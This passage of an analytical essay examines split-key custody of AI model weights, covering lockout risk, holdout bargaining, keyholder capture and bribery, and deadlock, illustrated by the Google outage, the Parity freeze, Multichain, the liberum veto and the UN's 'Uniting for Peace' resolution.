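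The Swiss postal service goes further in separating its four keys, holding them on machines that run four different operating systems so that a flaw in one should not affect the others. All four still appear to be under the postal service's authority, so the arrangement protects better against a bad software update than against a bad decision by management.

A weakness shared by several keyholders can make lockout much more likely. Suppose that four of nine keyholders store their shares on the same model of device, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that wipes every device of that model. Under a six-of-nine rule, the yearly chance of lockout rises from 0.064 per cent to about 1.06 per cent. Doubling the scheme to twelve of eighteen would cut the yearly chance of lockout from independent losses to about 0.0015 per cent, but if eight of the eighteen keyholders used the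 faulty model, the 1 per cent chance of lockout from the shared fault would remain. Moving one of the original four keyholders to another device is cheaper and cuts the chance of lockout to about 0.33 per cent, because the fault then causes lockout only if at least one of the other six shares is also missing.

A designer can therefore limit how many shares depend on any one manufacturer, building, program or government. None of these should be able to disable *n*−*k*+1 shares at once, so in a six-of-nine scheme at most three shares may depend on any one of them. In the nine-country project that Forethought sketched, the Five Eyes countries hold five of the nine shares. If those close allies all bought the same approved device for storing secrets, one defect could lock out the whole project.

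If keyholders in different countries have to meet at one secure site, a travel ban, war or epidemic can keep most of them away at once, even though their shares still work. Remote approval removes the need to travel but makes everyone depend on the same communication software. Keyholders who live far apart can also face the same legal restriction because of their nationality. It is unclear whether an order like the June 2026 directive to Anthropic would cover foreigners who only hold a share of a key, but a cautious lawyer might tell all the foreign keyholders to stop participating until a court had decided.

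### Smart cards in locked safes

Key shares can be intact and still unusable when someone needs them. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) opens with an outage of this kind at Google.

On 27 September 2012, Google's transport team told thousands of employees by email that the Wi-Fi password on the company's commuter buses had changed. Employees went to look up the new password in an internal password manager that Google had built for a small group of system administrators. The traffic overwhelmed the main copy of the service and then the backup copy. The service had run for five years without an outage, so the engineer on call had never dealt with one.

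Restarting the password manager required a smart card for a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that guards keys. Google kept these cards in safes at several offices, but not at the office where the engineer worked. A colleague in Australia could not open the safe there because its combination was stored in the password manager. Another colleague, in California, had memorised the combination of a different safe and fetched a card, but the service rejected it with an obscure error message. The Australians then spent an hour drilling into their safe, but their cards produced the same message. After another hour, the team realised that a green light on the card reader did not mean the card was inserted correctly. They turned the card over and the service restarted.

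Google had lost nothing, and it had spare cards on two continents. By the reasoning behind the table, the spares should have made failure very unlikely, but they did little good because the same obstacles affected all of them. Nobody on the team knew how to insert the card, so no card from any safe would have worked. The safe combination was a circular dependency, in which people need a system to repair that same system. Staff overcame it by drilling into a safe and because one employee remembered a combination.

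Split-key schemes for weights could contain similar circular dependencies. The list of keyholders' phone numbers might be on a server that failed in the same outage as the model. Engineers who rely on the model to write and debug their code might need it to fix the software that unlocks it. Joyner and colleagues warn that a recovery may also fail because digital certificates, which prove the identity of a person or machine, have expired since the system last ran normally. A keyholder who last took part three years ago might still have a valid share but be unable to prove her identity.

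These problems are hard to find without a rehearsal. Joyner and colleagues recommend making the emergency procedure a faster version of the ordinary one, so that staff practise it all the time. For a split key, this favours having the keyholders use their shares fairly often over granting long-lasting approvals that keep a service running without them. A developer can keep long approvals and still get the practice if the keyholders regularly decrypt a harmless test file with the same shares, devices and software. Practice doesn't prevent mechanical faults, such as the one that kept a safe shut in 2020 when the custodians of the internet's root signing key needed to open it.

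### The Parity freeze

In 2017, the owners of hundreds of cryptocurrency wallets lost access to their money even though they still had every key. Parity Technologies had written a popular wallet for Ethereum, a blockchain that can store and run programs. Each wallet was a small program that held ether, Ethereum's currency, and paid it out only when a set number of owners approved. To save space, the wallets all used one shared program, known as the library, to check approvals instead of each containing that code.

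Parity had put that library on the blockchain in July 2017, the day after thieves exploited a flaw in the previous version. The library was itself built like a wallet, but nobody had assigned it an owner. On 6 November, a user called devops199 claimed ownership of it and then triggered its self-destruct function. In a postmortem that month, Parity counted 587 affected wallets containing about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time. The owners still had their keys and could see the money on the blockchain, but no code was left to act on their approvals. Parity acknowledged that in August an outside programmer had recommended initialising the library, which would have prevented the takeover. Parity had treated the suggestion as a convenience to include in a later update.

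Restoring the library would have required Ethereum's users to adopt a special change to the whole network's rules. A formal proposal in 2018 divided them, and they never adopted it.

Adding owners to a wallet or lowering its quorum would not have helped, because every approval went through the same program. The table is based on the assumption that *k* good shares always open the lock, so it leaves out this kind of failure.

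Shamir's scheme is less exposed to the loss of software. The method for combining shares is published mathematics, so if the original software disappeared, any competent programmer could rewrite it. But this only helps keyholders who can read the numbers in their shares. Many security devices don't allow anyone to read what they store, and can only use it with software the manufacturer has signed. If the manufacturer closes, or issues a faulty update to every device, keyholders with working shares could be locked out, as the owners of the Parity wallets were. A share printed on paper in a bank vault avoids that risk but is easier to steal.

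### Secrets that can be replaced and secrets that cannot

The IACR was embarrassed and lost a month, but it could ask its members to vote again because they still knew how they wanted to vote. Google could probably have rebuilt much of its password manager by resetting the passwords one at a time with the services that had issued them. The owners of the ether in the Parity wallets could not replace it, because only the network's users acting together could have issued more.

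How serious the loss of a key is also depends on what the key is for. An organisation that loses a key it uses only to sign documents can create another and tell everyone to trust that one from now on. The key to a set of weights is a decryption key, and if it is lost, everything encrypted with it is lost too.

Backups of the encrypted weights protect against fire or a failed disk, but not against the loss of the key, because every copy needs the same one. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need on average about 10⁵¹ years to find a 256-bit key. An unencrypted backup would solve the problem, but whoever held it could bypass the keyholders' veto. Spare copies of the shares carry a smaller version of the same risk. When the Belgian university UCLouvain used the Helios voting system for an election, its organisers saved copies of every trustee's key on USB sticks,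 because losing one key would have prevented the count. As Benaloh and colleagues point out, each such copy is a new opportunity for theft.

If the key is permanently lost, the developer has to train the model again. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks spending on AI, estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had cost about $490 million to train. Epoch AI researchers had earlier found that the cost of the most expensive training runs was growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Extrapolating at that rate gives roughly $1.5 billion for a comparable model released in October 2026, fifteen months after Grok 4. Grok 4 was unusually expensive for its time, so many frontier models will have cost less.

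Retraining the model would cost the developer less than creating it did, since the developer would still have its data, its code and the results of the experiments that led to the design. Partly trained versions would save more money, if the missing key did not also protect them. But a large training run takes months, and a company that sells access to one leading model could lose more in sales during that time than it spent on computing.

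The new model would also differ from the lost one. Training involves random choices, so repeating the same process produces different weights and sometimes different behaviour, and the developer would have to repeat its safety tests. A similar model may be no use for an investigation. If OpenAI lost the key to the research prototype that it encrypted after the attack on Hugging Face, it could train another model in the same way, but could never be sure that the new one would have done what the old one did.

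To guard against lockout, a developer may be tempted to keep copies of all the shares. Benaloh and colleagues noticed the same temptation in elections. When a volunteer loses a key and the count fails, people tend to blame the organiser and the technology supplier, so both have a strong incentive to collect copies of every key in advance. Those copies would let them read people's votes, even if they have no wish to.

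### Choosing a quorum

A designer who can roughly estimate the harm from a lockout and from a compromise can use the formulas to choose *k*. Raising the quorum from five to six of nine causes a lockout when exactly four shares go missing, but prevents a compromise when someone controls exactly five. With *q* and *c* both equal to 5 per cent, the probabilities of those events are 126 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁵ and 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴. The first is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the second, so the higher quorum is worthwhile if a compromise would do more than 19 times as much harm as a lockout.

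If a lockout costs $1.5 billion, the harm threshold is about $28 billion. A seizure of power in a large country would surely do more harm than that. Requiring seven of nine keyholders instead of six is much harder to justify, because the ratio becomes 19³, or 6,859, and the threshold rises to about $10 trillion.

The better threshold depends on whether keyholders share a weakness. If four of the nine use the device with the 1 per cent chance of a common fault, that fault would leave five usable shares, which is enough to open a five-of-nine scheme but not a six-of-nine one. Requiring six shares is then the better choice only if a compromise would do at least about 260 times as much harm as a lockout, or $390 billion. Giving one of the four a different device lowers that ratio to about 91.

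## Holdouts and captured keyholders

A keyholder is a holdout if she can use her share but withholds her consent, and would give it in return for something she wants, such as money, chips or a favour. She may never state her demand. If she expects an offer, she can raise doubts and wait for it.

### What one keyholder's consent is worth

A holdout's bargaining power depends on whether the developer can turn to someone else. Game theorists analyse this using the core, the set of ways to divide a gain so that no group could do better on its own (Bachrach, Meir and colleagues, 2012, *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games*).

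Suppose a developer expects to gain $12 million by retraining a model, and three keyholders, A, B and C, must all consent. The developer is a fourth party to the bargain, because nobody gains anything without it. Any group that leaves out one of the four earns nothing, so no group can gain by breaking away. Every division of the $12 million is therefore in the core, including one that gives A nearly all of it. Another solution, the nucleolus, picks the division that leaves the least satisfied group as well off as possible. According to *Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014), the nucleolus splits the gain equally among the indispensable parties in games like this one, so each of the four would get $3 million.

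The outcome changes if approval from any two of the three keyholders is enough. If A asks for $1 million, the developer, B and C can retrain the model without her and share the full $12 million, so they have no reason to accept the $11 million that her demand would leave them. The same reasoning applies to any demand by B or C, so in the core the developer keeps everything and the keyholders get nothing. Bachrach and colleagues state more generally that when a group earns either the whole gain or nothing, only parties that every successful group needs can keep a share of it.

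The result changes if the keyholders own the project, as the nine countries would in Forethought's plan. Without a separate developer, nobody is indispensable under a two-of-three rule. For a division to be stable, each pair would have to receive at least $12 million, since any pair can earn that without the third keyholder. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least $36 million. That total counts each keyholder twice, so the three would need at least $18 million between them, and they have only $12 million. No division is therefore stable, which game theorists call an empty core. Whichever pair makes a deal, the keyholder left out can win over one of its members by offering more.

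Losing a single share restores the holdout's power in a two-of-three scheme. If C loses hers, the developer needs both A and B, and equal division would give the developer, A and B $4 million each. If each share has a 5 per cent chance of being lost each year, exactly one of three is lost in about 13.5 per cent of years, while a lockout happens in only 0.73 per cent. Under a six-of-nine rule, exactly three shares are lost in about 0.77 per cent of years, which is 12 times the chance of a lockout. The remaining six keyholders can still open the weights, but all six must approve, so any one of them can demand payment. A developer should therefore replace lost shares well before the last spare is gone, and has some reason not to tell the other keyholders how few spares remain.

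Bachrach and colleagues also analyse cases where players may be unavailable, which gives a spare keyholder some value. Under the two-of-three rule, with each keyholder unable to act 5 per cent of the time, A makes the difference when she can act and exactly one of the others can. This has a probability of 0.95 × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9 per cent. If everyone agrees terms before knowing who will be available, A can receive up to 9 per cent of the expected $12 million in the core, or about $1.1 million, for being on call. Under six of nine, the same calculation gives about half a per cent. A modest retainer is consistent with good faith, but a demand for a third of the gain on the day of the request is a sign that the keyholder knows nobody can replace her.

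### When keyholders refuse together

Competition among keyholders no longer protects the developer if they collude. Under a two-of-three rule, A and B can agree that neither will consent unless both are paid. C alone cannot meet the threshold, so the pair is as indispensable as the developer. The table assumes that indispensable parties divide the $12 million equally and that A and B, when they act together, bargain as one party and share the proceeds.

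| Situation | Developer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | $3m | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| 2 of 3 | $12m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 3, C's share lost | $4m | $4m | $4m | 0 |
| 2 of 3, A and B refuse together | $6m | $3m | $3m | 0 |

Murnighan and Roth (1980), in *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining*, tested a game of this kind on 250 male students in groups of three to seven. One player in each group owned a right shoe and the others each owned a left shoe. Any players who together held at least one of each could sell a pair for 100 points. The right-shoe owner was in the developer's position, and the left-shoe owners were like keyholders any one of whom could open the weights. The core gives the right-shoe owner all 100 points. Over ten rounds, right-shoe owners averaged 82.5 points when the left-shoe owners could not exchange messages and 71.4 when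 they could. Communication therefore raised the left-shoe owners' share from 17.5 points to 28.6, although a complete boycott would have needed all of them.

*Communication in Vertical Markets* (Möllers, Normann and Snyder, 2016) found a larger effect in a simulated market where one firm supplied others that competed with each other. Open discussion among all the firms let them restrict output to the monopoly level, and the competing firms took all the gains despite their weaker position. Keyholders could normally talk to each other, so the results with communication are the better guide to how they might behave. But neither experiment used people chosen for their integrity, and a good selection process should produce keyholders who are less willing to sell their consent.

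Under a six-of-nine rule, the smallest effective boycott has four members, and the developer can try to break it by paying one of them. If the four demand $1.5 million each, the developer can offer one of them $2 million and save $4 million, provided the other five keyholders consent. A boycott of five is harder to break because two members must defect. Closely allied governments may keep up the boycott anyway, since a member that took the money could lose far more in other dealings with its allies.

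*Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) found in a three-player experiment that stronger players earned more only when they could credibly threaten to leave one of the others out. Even then, the payoffs were considerably more equal than the nucleolus predicts, apparently because players cared about fairness. A developer that always waits for all nine keyholders as a courtesy may therefore lose much of the protection of a six-of-nine rule, because the keyholders will not believe it would go ahead with six.

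### The cost of agreement and the cost of being overruled

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock examined how many people should have to agree to a decision in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They considered a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. She faces two kinds of loss. The first is the harm she can expect from decisions others impose on her, which falls as the rule requires more people to agree and reaches zero when it requires everyone. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of bargains that never happen, which rises with the number required. She should choose the rule that minimizes the total. If reaching agreement involved no loss, she would always choose unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock point out in the next chapter, *The Rule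 of Unanimity*.

The difficulty of reaching agreement rises most steeply near unanimity. When everyone must agree, each voter has "a monopoly of an essential resource", namely consent, and can gain by being stubborn. Below unanimity, the others can replace someone who asks too much. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock describe some municipalities where an exception to the zoning rules goes ahead unless a fifth of the nearby property owners object. An owner who turns down compensation risks getting nothing, because too few neighbours may join the protest. A keyholder under a six-of-nine rule takes the same risk if she cannot count on three others to refuse.

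By this reasoning, moving from nine of nine to eight of nine should remove most of the holdout problem. It removes less of the problem for split keys, because shares get lost. At a 5 per cent yearly loss rate, exactly one of nine shares is lost in about 30 per cent of years, and under an eight-of-nine rule every remaining keyholder can then again block access alone. Under seven of nine, this happens when exactly two shares are lost, which occurs in 6.3 per cent of years.

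Buchanan and Tullock also recommend different rules for different decisions. Where a wrong decision could severely harm an individual, as with changes to property rights, they expect people to insist on something close to unanimity and accept the trouble of reaching it. Exporting model weights belongs in this category, but a routine restart does not. Their theory fits split keys poorly in one respect, because it describes a person who bears both the harm from wrong decisions and the effort of reaching agreement, whereas people who hold no key would suffer most of the harm if access to a model were wrongly approved. Keyholders who considered only the harm and effort they would bear themselves would set the quorum too low.

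One suggestion is to reduce the amount at stake in each bargain. A keyholder has less to gain by withholding a 90-day standing approval than by withholding indefinite permission. The drawback is that the approval must be renewed, so keyholders get four chances a year to hold out instead of a single chance.

### Resources that too many people can close

The legal scholar Heller (1998) called a resource an anticommons when many people can each keep everyone else from using it. It is the reverse of a commons, such as a shared pasture, which people overuse because nobody can exclude anyone. His main example was Moscow in the 1990s, where many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Heller blamed the way the state had divided rights over the shops, and identified 13 public or semi-public bodies that helped decide how owners could use commercial property.

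Sawers disputes the example in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* (2010). Kiosks and street traders dominate retail in many poor countries that never had Russia's tangled property rights. Sawers argues that traders stayed small because they could not borrow and a larger business attracted tax inspectors, corrupt officials and organised crime. He also found no figures on how many Moscow shops were empty. If he is right, giving each shop a single owner would not have filled it.

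The dispute matters for access to weights because a developer whose model sits idle might blame the keyholders when the real obstacle is a shortage of chips or an unfinished safety test. Lowering the quorum would then help little. Sawers also observes that the number of formal vetoes had little practical effect under Soviet rule, when officials had little individual autonomy, and that officials could demand payment for their consent after it ended. Nine keyholders who all depend on the developer for their income may likewise approve whatever it asks, which would avoid delay but provide no protection.

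Heller's argument applies directly to a nine-of-nine rule but only weakly to six of nine, because no single keyholder can exclude the others. It applies strongly again when a request needs several separate permissions. Suppose the developer needs a quorum of keyholders, an export licence, and the approval of the data-centre operator, its own board and an insurer. If each permission is granted 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the developer gets all five only 59 per cent of the time. Sawers adds that calling something an anticommons requires a judgement that people use it too little. Keyholders' job is sometimes to leave the weights unused, so disuse alone is not evidence of failure.

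### Capturing keyholders to open or to block

An outsider who controls a keyholder can make that keyholder approve or refuse access. Under a six-of-nine rule, the outsider needs to control six keyholders to open the weights and four to block access.

Blocking also requires less from each keyholder than opening does. To open the weights, the outsider needs a working share from each keyholder, and usually the device and password that go with it. To block access, the outsider only has to frighten or detain a keyholder, or take the device. Lost shares help only someone who wants to block. If two of nine keyholders have lost their shares, two captured keyholders can keep the weights shut, but opening them still takes six working shares. Suppose each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing a share and a separate 5 per cent chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to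 block. Each then has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable. If these events are independent, four or more keyholders are unavailable in about 0.83 per cent of years, 13 times the figure for lost shares alone. A single outsider would target several keyholders at once, so the true risk could be much higher.

Several parties might want to block access. A rival developer could profit from delaying the renewal of a competitor's standing approval. A foreign government whose own companies cannot match a model might want to keep the host country from using it. A faction inside the company that wants to abolish the veto can arrange a series of blocked requests and then present the keyholders as an obstacle to running the business.

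Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that countries could gain access to the leading country's model weights by threatening war or threatening to cut off components needed to make chips. If six of nine founders had to consent, the host could give in only if five other governments agreed. Threats can also come from within the project. Under Forethought's international plan, countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade. Whoever decides what counts as good standing could treat a refusal to decrypt as a breach, and a small country that depended on the trade might consent against its own judgement.

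A legal order can capture several keyholders without bribery, because it may reach everyone who lives in one country, works for one employer or stores a share with one company. An order to refuse is particularly easy to enforce because keyholders comply by doing nothing. It also gives them a respectable explanation for refusing, which a bribe does not. The limit of three shares per government, which guards against lockout, also prevents one government from blocking alone. However, if one company hosts six shares, a court in the country where it has its headquarters may be able to reach all six, wherever the keyholders live.

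### Bribery and the liberum veto

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, required unanimity for much of its history. Under the *liberum veto*, one deputy's objection could end the session and prevent it from passing anything. This is equivalent to a split key with an *n*-of-*n* quorum, where every keyholder must approve.

Teologia Polityczna describes the case that made the rule famous. In 1652, Siciński, the deputy for Upita in Lithuania, objected to extending the session and walked out. Nobody noticed at first. Then a second deputy protested and reminded the chamber of Siciński's objection, and the marshal, Fredro, suspended business in the hope that Siciński would return and withdraw it. Searchers could not find him. After almost two days, on 11 March, the marshal closed the session, and the deputies left without passing any resolutions. Because Siciński had objected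 and then left, nobody could negotiate with him or satisfy his objection. A split-key scheme can avoid this by letting a refusal lapse unless the keyholder remains available to discuss it, though the scheme would still lack a missing keyholder's share. It should also treat each request separately, so that an objection to one does not stop the others.

The practice spread, and during the reign of John III Sobieski, from 1674 to 1696, vetoes broke up about half of the sessions. In the first half of the eighteenth century, Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to block reforms that might have strengthened the Commonwealth. This is the cheapest form of capture to block. If a chamber had 150 deputies and each had a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of accepting a bribe, at least one would accept in 78 per cent of sessions.

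Foreign bribery alone does not explain why the rule lasted, and historians disagree about how much it mattered. Władysław Konopczyński's history of the veto long dominated the subject. According to Teologia Polityczna, its French edition spread the story of 1652 across Europe as a symbol of parliamentary decay, which obscured what the Sejm had achieved. ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto* describes a rule that at first protected minorities. Until the mid-seventeenth century, a single deputy, often speaking for a whole district, could use it to make the majority reconsider. Later, domestic political groups used it against each other. Czapliński asks whether nobles kept unanimity out of political inexperience or for substantial reasons. Grześkowiak-Krwawicz (2004) collects contemporaries' praise for the veto, which they called the soul, fortress and foundation of their freedom.

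These explanations are compatible. Foreign money worked because one deputy could break a session, and a bribed deputy could give the same reasons for his vote as a sincere one. Domestic rivals could exploit the rule just as easily. A broken session is therefore weak evidence of bribery unless a letter or payment record links the deputy to a foreign court. The Polish experience is a strong warning against requiring all nine keyholders to approve access, but it is less relevant to a rule requiring six of nine, where a foreign power would have to control four keyholders instead of one to block access.

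### Multichain's cloud account

Multichain, a service that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains, showed in 2023 that one person can control a key that looks widely shared. It signed transactions using multi-party computation across several servers, so in principle no single operator could move the funds.

On 21 May, Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the team as saying it then learned that the server operators' access had been revoked. The team said all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could access. According to The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China*, the police also took his computers, phones, hardware wallets and wallet recovery phrases.

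Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that in July the team blamed Zhaojun and his sister for unauthorised withdrawals of more than $130 million the week before. Zhaojun had been in custody for weeks by then, so it is unclear who used his access and how. The police later detained his sister too, and according to Crowdfund Insider's headline, she might have been holding $220 million. Nearly all of this comes from statements by the team, whose members had an interest in blaming others.

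Even so, the published facts show that the design was flawed, because whoever controlled the cloud account could shut out all the operators, although they held separate shares. One arrest was therefore enough to disable the service, whatever quorum the software required. If the shares were readable on the cloud servers, whoever controlled the account could also have accessed the funds.

A designer can find such a weakness by counting the people and companies that control the shares, rather than the shares themselves. Suppose nine keyholders store their shares with three cloud providers, three with each. Any two providers control six shares, enough to open or block a six-of-nine scheme, while one provider's three shares are too few to do either. Against anyone who can control a provider, the scheme is therefore no stronger than a two-of-three scheme. If one court has jurisdiction over two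 of the providers, the scheme is no stronger against that court than a single key.

### Testing a refusal

Extortion and principled refusal both block access to the weights, so a developer will want rules that distinguish them. These rules could fix keyholders' fees, require written reasons for refusal, or limit refusals to a list of permitted grounds.

A fixed fee removes money from the negotiation. The developer pays each keyholder the same amount for considering a request, whether or not it approves, and the rules forbid any other payment. Paying only for approvals would give every keyholder a reason to say yes. The fee does little to stop a government from holding out for chips, or to counter a captor who pays a keyholder more. It does make violations easy to recognise, because any request for something extra breaks the rules.

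A holdout who must give written reasons commits to a claim that others can check. Buchanan and Tullock observe that bargainers conceal how much they want a deal in order to get better terms, so a keyholder who wants a contract will probably cite safety. The developer can respond by meeting the stated concern while removing the private benefit. For example, if a keyholder refuses until an outside firm audits the model, an independent body can choose the firm. A keyholder worried about safety should usually accept this, while one who wanted the contract for a friend's company no longer has a reason to ask for the audit. Keyholders who refuse should also state what would change their minds. A keyholder who finds a new objection every time the developer meets the last one deserves suspicion, though honest reviewers also discover new problems as they learn more.

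A holdout has fewer excuses if the rules allow refusal only on limited grounds, such as a failed safety test, a misleading request or an illegal intended use. But nobody can list every danger in advance, and a leader who drafts the requests can phrase them so that no listed ground applies. Somebody other than the developer must also decide whether a ground is valid, and if that is a court, an urgent request may wait for months. Polish nobles, who had a right of veto, were reluctant to define it, especially in law, as Konopczyński remarked (cited by Grześkowiak-Krwawicz). The vagueness protected both unforeseen objections and corrupt ones.

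The main objection to all such tests is that a captured keyholder can supply good reasons, since an intelligence service can hire experts to write them. The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that one refusal in ten comes from a captured keyholder, and that 95 per cent of honest refusers and 90 per cent of captured ones give convincing reasons. A convincing statement then lowers the probability of capture only from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Conduct can be more informative. If 10 per cent of honest refusers and 70 per cent of captured ones would reject an independently chosen auditor, a keyholder who rejects one has about a 44 per cent chance of being captured, so is still more likely to be honest despite the large difference between the two groups.

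A failed test therefore justifies investigating the keyholder, but not ignoring the refusal. The reasons given for the refusal also need an answer, whoever wrote them. A bribed keyholder may point to a real flaw in a model, and the weights should then stay locked until the developer has fixed it. If there is no flaw, someone independent of the developer can look into why the keyholder claimed there was.

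Tests that apply only to refusals miss captured keyholders who approve, and that kind of capture is more dangerous. Someone who controls six keyholders and wants the weights opened will have all six consent promptly, and nobody will ask them why. The rules should also require written reasons for approvals, and the keyholders who did not approve should receive these reasons before the weights are opened.

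## Deadlock: when no side can assemble a quorum

In a deadlock, keyholders who can act disagree, and no side reaches the quorum. Under the six-of-nine rule, five countries might want to retrain a model before anyone uses it again, while four want to run it as it is.

A holdout wants something outside the request, such as chips or a contract, and once the developer provides it, the request goes ahead unchanged. In a deadlock, the keyholders disagree about the request itself, so satisfying one side takes something from the other. The disagreement may be sincere, or one side may exaggerate its objections to get a better compromise.

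The risk of deadlock depends on the quorum and the number of competing plans. The table assumes that nine keyholders choose independently and that each is equally likely to prefer any of the plans.

| Quorum | No quorum, two plans | No quorum, three plans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0% | 57% |
| 6 of 9 | 49% | 87% |
| 7 of 9 | 82% | 98% |

These figures are for a group that has no common view and never discusses the matter, so they overstate the risk of deadlock. If each keyholder has an 80 per cent chance of preferring the better of two plans, a six-of-nine scheme fails to reach a quorum only about 8 per cent of the time. The table still shows that a bare majority rule prevents deadlock only when there are two choices and everyone takes a side.

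### The default determines who wins

Every scheme has a default, which is what happens if no side reaches a quorum. Suppose nine keyholders disagree about whether a model should keep running, and changing the default takes six of them.

| Keyholders who want it running | Default: it runs | Default: it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Stops | Stops |
| 4 or 5 | Runs | Stops |
| 6 to 9 | Runs | Runs |

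With four or five keyholders in favour, the result depends on the default. Four keyholders can keep the model in use against the wishes of five if it runs by default, and can prevent five from using it if it stops by default. The side that the default favours has no need to end the deadlock and may not see it as a problem. For example, four keyholders who keep a model locked because they believe it is dangerous will say that the veto is working.

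A split key with no other rules at first favours those who want the model in use, then favours their opponents as servers restart. A standing approval delays this shift until the approval expires. In the retraining dispute, expiry would eventually leave the model switched off, an outcome neither side had proposed.

### Votes and keys in the nine-country project

Forethought says one advantage of its proposed coalition over a project led by the United Nations is that it would be less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. But the coalition could reach a stalemate of its own, because it counts votes by investment and keys by country.

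Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, and the United States has 52 per cent. Suppose it wants to move a model to a new data centre, which is not among the proposal's examples of major decisions. It can pass the decision alone, but any four of the nine founders can prevent it from being carried out by refusing to decrypt the weights there. If it instead votes to keep using a model that is already in memory, it needs no keys until the next restart.

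The proposal gives two different rules for major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights. Its summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, while its draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. Under the summary's rule, any major decision that passes already has the support of six founders, so enough founders should supply their key shares unless some shares are missing or a founder changes its mind.

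The draft treaty removes that link. The United States needs another 14⅔ percentage points to reach two thirds. The other eight founders together hold 15 points, and 23 more are for sale to new members. If new members bought enough of these and sided with the United States, they could pass a major decision against all eight of the other founders, who would still hold eight of the nine key shares.

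Companies could also buy some of the 23 points, and their shares in the project would carry no votes. The proposal doesn't specify whether this changes everyone else's percentage of the vote. If only voting shares count, and companies buy 22 of the 23 points, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78, which is exactly two thirds, and could make major decisions alone. The summary gives the United States 52 per cent of votes without qualification, which suggests that this isn't the intended reading, but a real treaty would have to rule it out.

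The simplest fix is to apply the summary's rule to every decision that requires the key. That would slow ordinary work, so the founders might prefer to grant standing approvals for routine decisions. Either way, before a dispute begins, they should settle which decisions need six countries, because once it has begun, each side will favour the classification that lets it win.

### A route round the Security Council veto

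The United Nations has tried to get around deadlock without abolishing the veto that causes it. A substantive resolution of the Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. In June 1950, the Council could recommend military help for South Korea because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviets then returned and began vetoing resolutions on Korea. According to *Uniting for Peace* (Johnson, 2014), the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, proposed a way for the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, to take up matters blocked by a veto.

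The resulting resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), applies when "lack of unanimity of the permanent members" stops the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly can then meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Today, nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call the session. The Council's decision to call one is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

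France and Britain could not block UN action with their vetoes in 1956, after Israel invaded Egypt with their support. They vetoed Security Council resolutions calling for Israel to withdraw, but the Council then voted seven to two to call the General Assembly into session, according to the UN Security Council's *119 (1956). Resolution of 31 October 1956* (1956). France and Britain cast the two votes against. The Assembly called for foreign forces to leave and authorised the first UN peacekeeping force, according to the United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024).

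The procedure has been much weaker against a permanent member that ignores the Assembly. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Security Council voted eleven to one to call an emergency session of the Assembly. The Assembly demanded a complete withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Later resolutions suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council and recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe set up, according to the United Nations University's *11th Emergency Special Session* (2024, updated August 2026). But the Assembly was still debating the war on 24 February 2026, four years after the invasion, when it adopted another text (United Nations, *Eleventh Emergency Special Session*). When the Security Council does nothing, troops stay where they are, so deadlock favours a permanent member that has already invaded.

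The Assembly can recommend measures by a two-thirds majority, but only the Council can compel states to act. The 1950 resolution therefore moved the power to put a matter on the agenda and issue a formal judgement from five governments to a large majority of members, but left the power to compel with the Council. A majority that creates a way around another party's veto may later find itself in the minority, as the United States did after proposing the resolution. By Johnson's count in 2014, states had used the procedure after Soviet vetoes in five cases and after American, British or French vetoes in another five. The United States had cast or joined the veto in four of the latter five.

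The Soviet government objected in 1950 that the resolution's wording was biased against whoever cast the veto. Johnson explains that a permanent member that cast a veto would usually claim to have saved the Council from a bad decision, not to have made it fail in its duty. A fallback rule for model weights that applies whenever keyholders "fail to agree" has the same defect, because it treats a principled refusal as a failure.

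An equivalent for the nine-country project would let all its member countries debate a blocked request and publish a recommendation, but only the founders would hold keys. This is a modest remedy because it adds no other way to unlock the weights. Four founders with a weak case might give way after a large vote against them, but four with a strong case could keep the weights locked.

### Two equal owners and a custodian

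TransPerfect, a profitable translation company with more than 3,500 full-time employees, shows what happens when a court can end a deadlock. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded it in 1992 while living together as business students. She ended their engagement in 1997. Elting owned half the shares, Shawe owned 49 per cent and his mother owned 1 per cent, which he treated as his own. Elting and Shawe were the only directors, so every board decision needed both of them, as in a two-of-two key scheme.

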